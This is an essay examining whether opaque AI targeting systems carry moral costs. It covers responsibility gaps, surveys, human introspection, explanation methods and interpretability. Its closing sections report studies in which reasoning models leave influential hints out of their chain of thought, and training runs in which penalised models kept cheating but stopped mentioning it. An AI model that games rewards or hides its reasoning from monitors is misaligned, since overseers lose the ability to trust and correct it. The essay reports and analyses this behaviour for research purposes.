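Campaigners against autonomous weapons often appeal to human dignity. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects that these weapons kill without being able to understand the value of a human life, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. It credits Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, with first warning about the weapons, in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council.

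If this objection succeeds, it also succeeds against the open system inside an autonomous weapon, because a list of messages, calls and addresses is a set of data points too. Human Rights Watch raises other concerns about opacity. It warns that operators who don't understand a system may fail to notice that it discriminates, and, like Kwik and van Engers, it worries that opacity could shield people from prosecution.

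Vredenburgh's argument does concern opacity, but she developed it for civil institutions. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities execute without ever telling him the charge. She then turns to Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex, proprietary model to decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain its results. She argues that people subject to a powerful institution they can't leave need to know its rules so that they can follow them and challenge mistakes. She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy" and thinks it is important enough to justify a right to explanations, provided that they aren't too burdensome to give.

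Part of this applies to the city. The law of war gives civilians a rule they can follow, which is to stay out of the fighting. If the software gives weight to calls from fighters, the taxi driver can follow that rule and still end up on the list, and he has no way of knowing that he should stop answering his phone. But he would be no better off with the open system. The army would keep its criteria secret, because fighters who learned them would evade them, and Vredenburgh's condition about cost probably allows this. The army also couldn't give him a hearing before the strike. *No right to an explanation* argues that even in civil life, people in most cases have no right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. So this argument may support telling the public more about how armies choose targets in general, but it doesn't show that the army loses anything by choosing the opaque system.

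#### The dead receive no explanation

One objection is that armies never explain themselves to the people they kill. A gunner who shells a trench says nothing to the men in it, and they would die even if he did.

But Nagel's condition is about what attackers could say. The gunner could tell the men in the trench that they had been firing on his side. Needing such a justification restrains attackers before they act, whether or not anyone hears it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, holds that grieving relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. Lazar, in *New Draft*, a summary of his paper on the political value of explanations, argues that people with power must be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools they use, to members of their political community. Otherwise, those members can't tell whether the power is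 being used legitimately. This gives citizens of the army's own country a claim to know why it kills, though perhaps not the people of the city, who may belong to a different community.

Landmines are a harder case, because a soldier who lays one has no reason to give the particular person who later steps on it. Sparrow thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, and that shows contempt for the value of each life. If he is right, armies' use of weapons with this flaw is no defence of opaque software. Someone who objects to mines only because of the number of civilians they kill will not be persuaded by Sparrow, and probably not by Nagel either.

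### Someone to answer for it

Sparrow's own argument begins with an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has identified the soldiers correctly. If a human pilot had done this, we would try him for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an autonomous aircraft does it.

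He considers the programmers, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they can't control what it does after it has learned from experience, any more than parents can control their grown children. He considers the officer who sent it. Officers who order artillery fire accept the risk that shells will land off target, and we hold them responsible when that happens. But the more a weapon chooses for itself, Sparrow thinks, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. That leaves the machine, and we can't hold it responsible unless we can punish it, which would require it to suffer. His argument is therefore:

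1. An army may use a weapon only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the choices of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
3. So armies may not use such weapons.

Philosophers call the problem in the second premise the responsibility gap. Sparrow compares it to the use of child soldiers, who are too young to be held responsible for choices that their commanders don't fully control. He defends the first premise by arguing that we treat our enemies like vermin, without even minimal respect, if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them.

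The gap in Sparrow's example does not depend on the machine being opaque. He stipulates that the aircraft had reasons for the bombing, and suggests what they might have been, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or the fear it would cause among other enemy soldiers. Investigators could find those reasons in a clear log and still, on his view, have nobody to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, by contrast, proposes that engineers should design military robots to respond appropriately when people blame them. Engineers could attempt this with an opaque robot or a transparent one, whether or not it would help.

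#### Can the commander answer for choosing the system?

The usual reply to Sparrow is that the person who decides to use a weapon can answer for what it does. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully. Other philosophers propose that people can close the gap by accepting responsibility instead of waiting for others to assign it. The people who design, build and use a weapon would take a "moral gambit", agreeing in advance to answer for whatever it does, including what nobody could have foreseen. They would have to agree freely and with full knowledge of the risks. These philosophers allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because they don't think a commander's willingness to take the blame makes it permissible to use a lethal weapon whose behaviour she can't predict.

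In the equal-accuracy test, however, the commander knows that nine of the 909 people on the list are civilians, and she knows this equally well with either system. If she orders strikes on everyone on the list, we can hold her responsible for that decision and for the nine civilian deaths she knew would follow. Opacity makes no difference to how much blame she deserves. In practice it might, because armies usually know less about how often an opaque system will fail, but that is again a derivative cost.

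Answering for a death involves more than accepting blame for it, though. If Sparrow is right that relatives are entitled to the reasons as well as the name of the person responsible, we can build a different argument on the same foundation:

1. When an army deliberately kills someone, somebody must be able to say why it killed that particular person.
2. People who cannot know why a system selected him cannot fully say why the army killed him.
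3. So when an army kills people whom an opaque system selected, nobody can fully answer for their deaths.

Suppose the taxi driver was one of the nine civilians, and his brother asks the commander why she had him killed. With the open system, she could say that fighters had called him forty times in a month and that the army mistook him for one of them. With the opaque system, she could say that he was on a list that is right 99 times in 100. That would be an honest answer, and she would not be evading responsibility. But it would explain only why she trusted the list, not why he was on it, and she would have to give the same answer to all nine families and to the families of the 900 fighters.

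We accept answers of this kind elsewhere. Suppose a health authority approves a vaccine knowing that it will kill one person in a million. When someone dies, officials may be able to say only that the vaccine saves far more people than it harms, and most of us would consider that an adequate answer. Similarly, a gunner whose shell drifts onto a farmhouse can explain why he fired and why shells sometimes drift, but we don't expect him to explain why this one hit that family and not the one next door.

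But the army singled out the taxi driver, whereas the health authority didn't single out the patient who died, nor the gunner the farmhouse. The army put the driver's name on a list, found his address and sent an aircraft there, so somebody ought to be able to say why it chose him. If this is right, the moral cost of opacity depends heavily on what the system selects. When an opaque network recognises tanks, the commander can still tell the crew's relatives that the army attacked them because they were in an enemy tank. She doesn't need to know which pixels the network relied on. Opaque software that names individuals in a city gives her no comparable reason for attacking them.

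The cost also shrinks if analysts treat the score as a lead and then find their own evidence. If they read the man's messages and discover the ambushes, the commander can cite the messages as the reason for targeting him, and it hardly matters why the software flagged him. Sparrow describes the converse case, a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot fires the missile, but as long as he relies on the display, we still have to ask who is responsible for the judgements behind the display.

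Whether the missing answer is a moral loss or only a disappointment to the brother depends on an older dispute about how we must justify what we do to other people. Nagel contrasted two views. On the first, each of us is a small being dealing with others face to face, who must justify our acts to the people they affect. On the second, we are benevolent bureaucrats distributing benefits and harms, who need only show that the overall result is good. The second view implies that the commander's answer lacks nothing, because the list really was as good as any the army could have had, while the first implies that she owed the brother something she could not give. The second view is harder to live by than it looks, since few of its defenders would be content with the commander's answer if the dead man were their own brother. This is not a decisive reason to reject it, because grief makes people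 want many things that nobody owes them.

### What the public prefers

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put a version of the equal-accuracy test to 150 people in the United States, and excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. They described three kinds of AI. A "process-hidden" AI cannot give an accurate account of how it reached its output. A "machine-reasoning" AI can, but its reasoning may feel foreign. A "human-reasoning" AI can too, and is designed to approach problems as a thoughtful, informed person would. Participants chose which they would prefer to rely on in 16 domains, assuming all three were equally accurate overall.

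A statistically significant majority chose the human-reasoning AI in five of the 16. These included advice on moral dilemmas, eligibility for bail, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, and military targeting. Participants were least likely to care which AI they used when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling a meeting.

So people seem to want more than accuracy from a system that helps decide whom to kill. But we can't tell from the survey how much they object to opacity, because the option they preferred was both transparent and human-like. Someone might have chosen it for military targeting because she wanted human reasoning, without minding much whether she could see that reasoning. The phrase "thoughtful, informed person" may also have made the option more attractive.

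Keswani and colleagues came closer to separating the two when they asked about driverless cars and kidney transplants. Participants ranked six systems, placing two human-reasoning AIs first and second and a machine-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and that users could modify third. This suggests that people value openness even when the reasoning is unfamiliar. However, users could not modify the only AI that hid its process, so some participants may have ranked it lower for that reason. A better test would ask people to choose between two targeting systems that differ only in whether they reveal their reasons. Even then, some participants might not believe that the two were equally accurate.

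A much larger survey suggests that the absence of a human troubles people most. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. Respondents in every country gave the lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents were more accepting of AI that identifies potential targets for air strikes, which is roughly what the software in the city does.

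Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected on principle gave lower ratings to the autonomous defence system, but their objection was almost unrelated to their ratings of the six uses as a whole. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI is good for society. The survey did not mention opacity or hold accuracy equal, so we can't infer that people would accept an opaque score if a human approved the strike.

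Neither result can settle what armies owe to the people they kill. A majority can be wrong about that, particularly when thinking about someone else's city. Keswani and colleagues asked people which AI they would like to rely on, which puts them in the commander's position, and the nine countries in the larger survey did not include Ukraine or any other active war zone. People who live next door to a man with a score of 94 might care far more about the error rate than about anyone's reasons, or they might most want to know why the army thought he was worth the risk to them.

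## Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

The commander in the city cannot say why the software gave a man a score of 94. If she relied on her best analyst instead, he could give her reasons for thinking the man is a fighter. But psychologists have found that the reasons people give for a judgement are often not what led them to it. Armies have always trusted people with lethal decisions despite this, so it may be unfair to reject software for the same fault.

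### How well people know their own reasons

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson published the classic evidence in 1977. In one study they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

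In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

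Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment from 1931, in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of turning it into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first shown some people a hint he knew to be useless, and all of them said that it had helped and the real one had not.

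Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Raters who did not know which choices were real found the explanations of false choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had. Researchers have since found this "choice blindness" in moral decisions and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

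People may notice more than they admit, however. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a computer while measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first of two versions, 41 people chose between colour photographs. Afterwards they correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time, and their pupils had also widened at those swaps. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they had not chosen. This should not reassure an army, because it suggests that people will defend a decision they know isn't theirs if they think the situation requires it.

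*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study concerns the causes of people's decisions, which introspection was never supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and chose one pair without knowing what caused her to choose it. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't show that people know what caused their decisions. Better reasons for caution are that nothing was at stake in these experiments and that Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. An analyst who spends three weeks assembling a file probably knows more about why he reached his conclusion than a shopper choosing between identical stockings.

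### The double standard

In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air strike on girls cutting grass with sickles, having mistaken them for armed men building a fighting position. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, points out that the soldiers had been attacked in the area every day of the previous week, and thinks this led them to see weapons where there were none. If she is right, they could not have told their commander the real reason for their report. Kovite, a lawyer for the American Red Cross and a US Army reservist, hopes that explainable AI will one day be more transparent than soldiers.

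Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude instead that we ask too much of algorithms. They wrote about civil decisions, but we can adapt their argument to war:

1. Nobody can see how a person gets from evidence to a judgement, and the person's own account is an unreliable guide.
2. We trust people with lethal decisions anyway.
3. If opacity does not disqualify a person from making a decision, it does not disqualify a machine that makes the decision equally well.
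4. So opacity alone does not disqualify a machine from lethal decisions.

A veteran analyst might be exactly as accurate as the software. If the commander asked why he thought a man was a fighter, the analyst would give reasons, but they would be no better a guide to what convinced him than the shoppers' reasons were. It is hard to see why the man, or his neighbours, should prefer that he die because of the analyst's judgement rather than the software's. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a possible explanation for why we feel otherwise: people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions. If so, we may feel that an opaque system lacks something because we overestimate how well we understand human decision-makers.

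Zerilli and colleagues still think software should explain its decisions as we expect a judge to, by saying which factors counted and how much. A judge does not have to describe what her neurons were doing. By that standard, the army would not have to explain the network's weights, but it would have to say which factors led to the score of 94 and how much each one counted.

### Handling software like a dog

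The philosopher Nathan Wood made a related argument about the armed forces in a 2024 article on explainable AI. He argued that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, or only AI simple enough to explain easily. When a system is opaque, explanations mostly help the people who design and repair it. Soldiers need to know what it will do and when it is likely to go wrong, and they learn this by training with it. An explanation might even make them less careful, because they may think a system that explains itself is less likely to err.

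Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers should treat opaque systems roughly as handlers treat working dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but she has a feel for how it behaves and can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Under Wood's proposal, the people who will use a system in war would join the project while developers are still training the system, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when it is safe to use and refuse to use it when it is not. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong. They would also answer for whatever the system does, as a handler does for her dog.

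Wood sees limits to the comparison. Soldiers might grow too fond of machines they should be willing to lose, and he mentions a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. He also accepts that explanations could help an experienced handler, and thinks only research on real teams can show whether they do more good than harm.

The proposal suits systems whose handlers can watch them often and soon learn whether they were right, such as a drone that identifies vehicles on a training range. It doesn't suit the software in the city, because the commander sees only a number and the army may never find out whether a man it killed was a fighter. She therefore has little chance to develop a feel for the software's mistakes. Developers may also retrain the software overnight, while a dog changes little from day to day. And a handler can't fully explain her gut feeling either,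 so an army would have to test whether it is reliable.

### Accuracy without explanation

Medicine offers some support for relying on what we can't explain. The bioethicist Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments based on plausible but mistaken theories. London concluded that when our knowledge of causes is this incomplete, proving that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works.

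Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and recognised it about 30 seconds sooner on average. Turning the software off because its outputs can't be explained would lead to more deaths, as would refusing to use an opaque network that is much better than tired soldiers at telling an ambulance from an armoured car.

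London's argument depends on proven accuracy, which is much easier to establish in medicine, where doctors can run trials and learn what happened to each patient. Doctors can also check a result independently. Robbins describes a network that classifies moles from photographs better than dermatologists do. If it classifies a mole as malignant, the patient has a biopsy, which doesn't depend on the network's reasoning. Even this network's overall accuracy hides its poor performance on dark skin. The commander has no equivalent of a biopsy unless her analysts find independent evidence.

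Even perfect trials would leave a moral difference. Patients take aspirin for their own benefit and can usually refuse it. The people in the apartment building get no benefit from the strike, and nobody asks for their consent. A good record may be enough to justify a risk I accept for my own benefit, but not one that someone else imposes on me for theirs.

### If we know the right reasons, why use opaque AI?

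Robbins himself would not use opaque AI to select targets. He thinks that some decisions require an explanation, no matter who or what makes them, and he includes weapons targeting among the common examples. One might try to meet this requirement by building AI that explains itself, but he argues that this would be pointless:

1. An explanation gives a person control over a decision only if she can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable.
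2. She can tell this only if people already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If they know that, programmers can write those considerations into ordinary software, whose reasons anyone can read.
4. So decisions that require an explanation do not need opaque AI.

Robbins uses the example of a bank whose system gives reasons for rejecting applicants. The bank would overrule a rejection if the reason was that the applicant was short, but accept it if the reason was his heavy debts. However, a bank that already knows that debts matter and height doesn't could simply write a program that looks at debts.

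The argument does show that an explanation is of little use to someone who has no standard for judging it. It also gives the army, which knows what makes a man a lawful target, a reason to explain why it doesn't look for those things directly.

The third step is weaker, because people can know which considerations matter without knowing how to detect or weigh them. For example, it matters whether a man is carrying a mortar, but nobody can write down rules that reliably recognise a mortar in drone footage. A learned network might recognise one, and an analyst could then look at the footage herself. Likewise, a bank may know that debt and income both matter without knowing which combination of them best predicts repayment. So opaque AI still has a use, but the argument suggests limiting it to finding evidence that people can assess for themselves, such as messages about a planned ambush.

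### What people can do that software cannot

Even if everything the psychologists have found is right, people differ from software in some ways that have little to do with opacity. A person can refuse to take part in a killing. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to pass on a warning of an American nuclear attack, and the warning proved false. A court can also punish someone who should have refused. But a transparent scoring rule can't refuse or be punished either, so these differences are reasons to keep people in charge whether the software is opaque or transparent. Opacity matters here only indirectly, because people rarely refuse unless something alerts them to a mistake, and a score without an explanation gives them few signs of one.

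People also share a moral vocabulary. An officer can tell a new soldier not to endanger a funeral without defining one, and the soldier will understand that the order covers a burial with unfamiliar customs. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* makes a similar point in reply to Zerilli and colleagues. Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that its opacity is more dangerous because the hidden processes behind human decisions change slowly, are much the same in everyone and are comparatively safe, while those of AI systems change quickly and vary with their data and goals. An analyst might mistake one tank for another in the smoke, but he would not identify a vehicle from the ground around it, as Shaya's radar network did.

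Human judgement in war is hard to call "safe", since soldiers have massacred civilians out of fear and revenge. But armies have had centuries to learn how people fail and far less experience with neural networks, which justifies asking more of opaque software for now. It doesn't show that machine opacity is worse in itself, and Hill accepts that there might be no relevant difference if AI became as stable and predictable as humans are.

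#### One mistake, many copies

Wood notes that a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, whereas one dog's mistakes don't spread to other dogs. Suppose each of the city's 1,000 taxi drivers has a 1% chance of being mistaken for a fighter. If analysts judge each driver independently, they will mistake about ten for fighters, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose one model judges all the drivers, and there is a 1% chance it has a flaw that makes it mistake every one of them. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but the model will make either none or 1,000.

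A second copy of the model also can't provide a useful second opinion, because it would always give the same answer as the first. Two independent analysts would both misidentify the same driver only once in 10,000 cases.

Real analysts are less independent than this. They attend the same courses, and after a week of attacks they may all be too quick to identify people as fighters. A transparent rule would also repeat its mistakes as consistently as an opaque model, so opacity does not cause the repetition. But opacity makes a shared flaw harder to find, and finding it matters much more when a single model is used everywhere. If engineers do find the flaw, however, they can correct every copy of the model at once, which an army cannot do with its officers.

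#### Asking before the strike

I think the most important difference is that the commander can question an analyst before anyone dies. His answer may misdescribe how he reached his judgement, but she mainly needs to know whether the facts justify the strike, and she can check the facts he cites. Kovite relates that Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning: it showed only five missiles, the detection system was new, the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radar had not confirmed it. He also reported "a funny feeling in my gut", which Kovite suspects decided the matter. Even if it did, his reasons were good, and another officer could have assessed them without knowing about the feeling. The experiments show that people are poor at identifying what caused their judgements, but they don't show that people can't give evidence for those judgements.

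Questioning a human decision-maker doesn't always prevent a mistake. In 2015 American forces mistakenly attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile, assuming that the aircrew had the right building. But someone listening could have noticed that assumption, whereas an AI system's score of 94 comes with no reasoning to criticise.

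When a score is the only evidence, machine opacity is worse than ordinary human opacity. But people can be just as opaque. Suppose the analyst, when pressed, can say only that he has a feeling about the man and that his feelings are right 99 times in 100. The commander then knows no more about why the man should die than she would from the software's score. Zerilli and colleagues are right that the same standard should apply to people and machines, but an army could meet it by refusing to kill on either an unexplained hunch or an unexplained score.

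## Can an AI system's explanations remove its opacity?

If nobody can question a score of 94, an obvious remedy is software that explains its scores. An army could choose among several kinds of explanation, and it should first check whether each is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output and isn't just a plausible story. Even a faithful explanation can omit something the commander needs to know, and she can misread it even if it is complete.

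### Which inputs raised the score

Some explanation methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output. For an image, the result is usually a heatmap over the picture. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German defence company and a research institute, describes a hypothetical submarine whose software cannot determine whether a boat is military or civilian. The heatmap shows that a harpoon pushed the result towards "military". An operator who recognises the harpoon as fishing gear can discount it.

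The same idea works for phone records, with numbers instead of a coloured picture. Suppose the average adult in the city scores 30 and the man scores 94, and two facts account for the difference: fighters often call him, and he has moved house three times. Engineers replace one fact at a time with the city's average and run the network again. He scores 40 with only the calls and 40 with only the moves. Putting the calls in before the moves adds 10 points, but putting them in after the moves adds 54. A common method is to take a fact's average contribution over every possible order, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives the calls and the moves 32 points each.

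These numbers correctly add up to 64, but they could mislead the commander. She would probably conclude that either fact alone counts heavily against a man, when each adds only 10 points by itself and most of the score comes from having both. A network with hundreds of inputs has far more combinations than any list of contributions can show. The list also doesn't show what the calls were about, so a taxi driver and a man who plans ambushes could both get 32 points for them.

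To test whether such a list is faithful, engineers can remove the inputs it ranks highest and see whether the score falls more than when they remove others. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should then change substantially. Some methods passed, but others produced almost the same maps as before. Those maps had looked convincing because they largely traced the edges of objects.

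### What would have changed the score

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Suppose the software flags everyone who scores 80 or more. A program searches for the smallest change to the man's record that would bring his score below 80, and reports that without the calls from fighters he would have scored 40. Engineers can check this by running the network on the altered record.

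An explanation can be very useful. An analyst who learns that the flag depends on phone calls to the man can check who else calls him and discover that hundreds of strangers do, mostly late on Friday nights. She might then guess that he drives a taxi.

However, he would also have scored 40 if he had not moved house. Both counterfactuals are true, but a developer can make the case against the man look fairly strong by showing the commander the one about calls, or flimsy by showing her the one about moves. The search can also produce a person who could not exist, such as a man who never moved but whose phone spends every night at a new address. The network may behave oddly on such a record because it has never processed one like it, and then the counterfactual reveals little about how it treats real people.

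### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argued in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, its users don't know which case.

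Her argument is strong against the common technique of building a simple model to imitate a complicated one and presenting the imitation as the explanation. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which describe only one feature of a model's behaviour and can do so with complete accuracy. But as Keswani and colleagues point out, there is usually no clear way to turn these into a full account of how a model produced its output.

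A readable model avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. Suppose the army replaces its network with a scorecard that gives a man 50 points if his messages discuss an attack, 30 if drone footage shows him carrying munitions, and 14 if known fighters called him at least 30 times in a month. Anyone can see how a man reached 94 and which parts to dispute. Nobody has to test whether the explanation matches the calculation, because the scorecard is the whole calculation.

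The scorecard does not show why munitions are worth 30 points and not 20, and its inputs may be opaque, for example if another network classified the object in the footage as a mortar. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB note that military software often layers neural networks and written rules. They say people need to understand both the individual layers and how they combine, and call this highly challenging.

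#### Does readability cost accuracy?

Medicine offers evidence on both sides. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a neural network scored 0.86 and a simpler statistical model 0.77. The researchers still chose the simpler model. Another program had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what similar patterns it had also learned.

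So in the 1990s, the more readable models were less accurate. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues built a model that shows the effect of each input, and of some pairs of inputs, as a graph. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and doctors could see the asthma effect and remove it. Rudin gives a similar example from American courts, where a few rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted new arrests about as well as a secret commercial score.

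These successes all involve tables, in which each column already means something, such as a patient's age. A single pixel or a moment of sound has no such meaning, and people can't write down the rules for recognizing objects from them, as with the mortar in drone footage. For perception, then, readable models are less accurate, probably by a lot.

The city's phone records are closer to a hospital's tables than to radar images, so the army should not assume that it needs an opaque network to score them. Wolf's point about proxies suggests that it might need one, because a network can combine hundreds of weak signals, while a scorecard with hundreds of lines is no longer readable. But the army could be giving up a readable model for an advantage too small to measure. If the network wrongly flags 0.3% of civilians and the scorecard 0.5%, a test on 300 known civilians would produce about one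 false flag for the network and one or two for the scorecard.

It could also use opaque networks only to find evidence that analysts can check themselves, as Robbins's argument suggests, and then combine that evidence in a readable scorecard.

### Looking inside the network

Some researchers try to understand a network by studying its internal parts. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the simplest method, the linear probe. To apply it in the city, engineers would run the records of known taxi drivers and of other people through the network, then average the activity of its units for each group. The difference between the two averages is the pattern for taxi drivers. If the man's record also produces that pattern, the network contains information that he probably drives a taxi.

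The network might not use that information, though. To find out, engineers can suppress the pattern while the network runs and see whether the score changes. This is the main way to test whether claims about a network's internals are faithful. Probes are also limited to detecting the information someone chose to look for.

Researchers once hoped for much more. According to the same post, they found in 2023 that concepts correspond to combinations of units rather than single units, and they began using other AI models to map these combinations. In one network with 512 units, they found a combination that seemed to represent God. But over the next two years, the methods that had worked on small networks failed on real language models, and different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. Combinations with neat labels turned out to be vague. The one labeled "God", for example, might respond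 to any awe-inspiring text. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well.

Two leading interpretability teams have since changed priorities. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved.

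The tools are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a new version of a "lens" that turns a language model's activity halfway through a calculation into a list of words. In their tests it recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. For an army, such tools are more promising for investigators who have months to work than for a commander who must decide within a morning. They may also work less well on the city's network. Some of a language model's internal activity naturally corresponds to words because the model learns from human writing, but a network that learns from call times and changes of address is less likely to develop anything we could name.

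### The written reasoning of language models

An army could instead give the man's file to a language model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving a score. This text might look like an analyst's report, with an argument and references to particular messages, but it is also an output of the model and may omit what drove the score.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning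 that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an officer should not take a long, detailed argument as a sign that nothing has been left out.

Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. He asked 498 questions with six kinds of hint and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and larger models did not do reliably better. Such figures depend heavily on the method, so none of them should be quoted as the faithfulness of language models in general. One way of grading the reasoning gave an average of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

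The differences between hints matter more for an army. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% when it was an expert's opinion and 35.5% when it was supposedly the model's own earlier answer. A targeting file could easily contain the last two kinds, such as a note that a colonel suspects the man and the system's own score of 91 from last week. If these raised the new score, the written reasoning might cite only the man's phone calls, and the commander would take it as independent support for the colonel's suspicion.

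The officer might not see the full reasoning anyway. If she received only the final answer, she would miss most of what the reasoning disclosed. Young also searched for words associated with each hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, a model might give the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Researchers can also edit the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. In work cited by Young, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a good deal from task to task.

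#### Training can make the reasoning less faithful

Developers can make a model more opaque by trying to improve what it writes. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that when trainers penalised models for writing about cheating, most of the cheating continued but the models stopped writing about it.

Google later did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run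 where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, such words stayed about as common as before, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible. The run was small and did not produce a released model.

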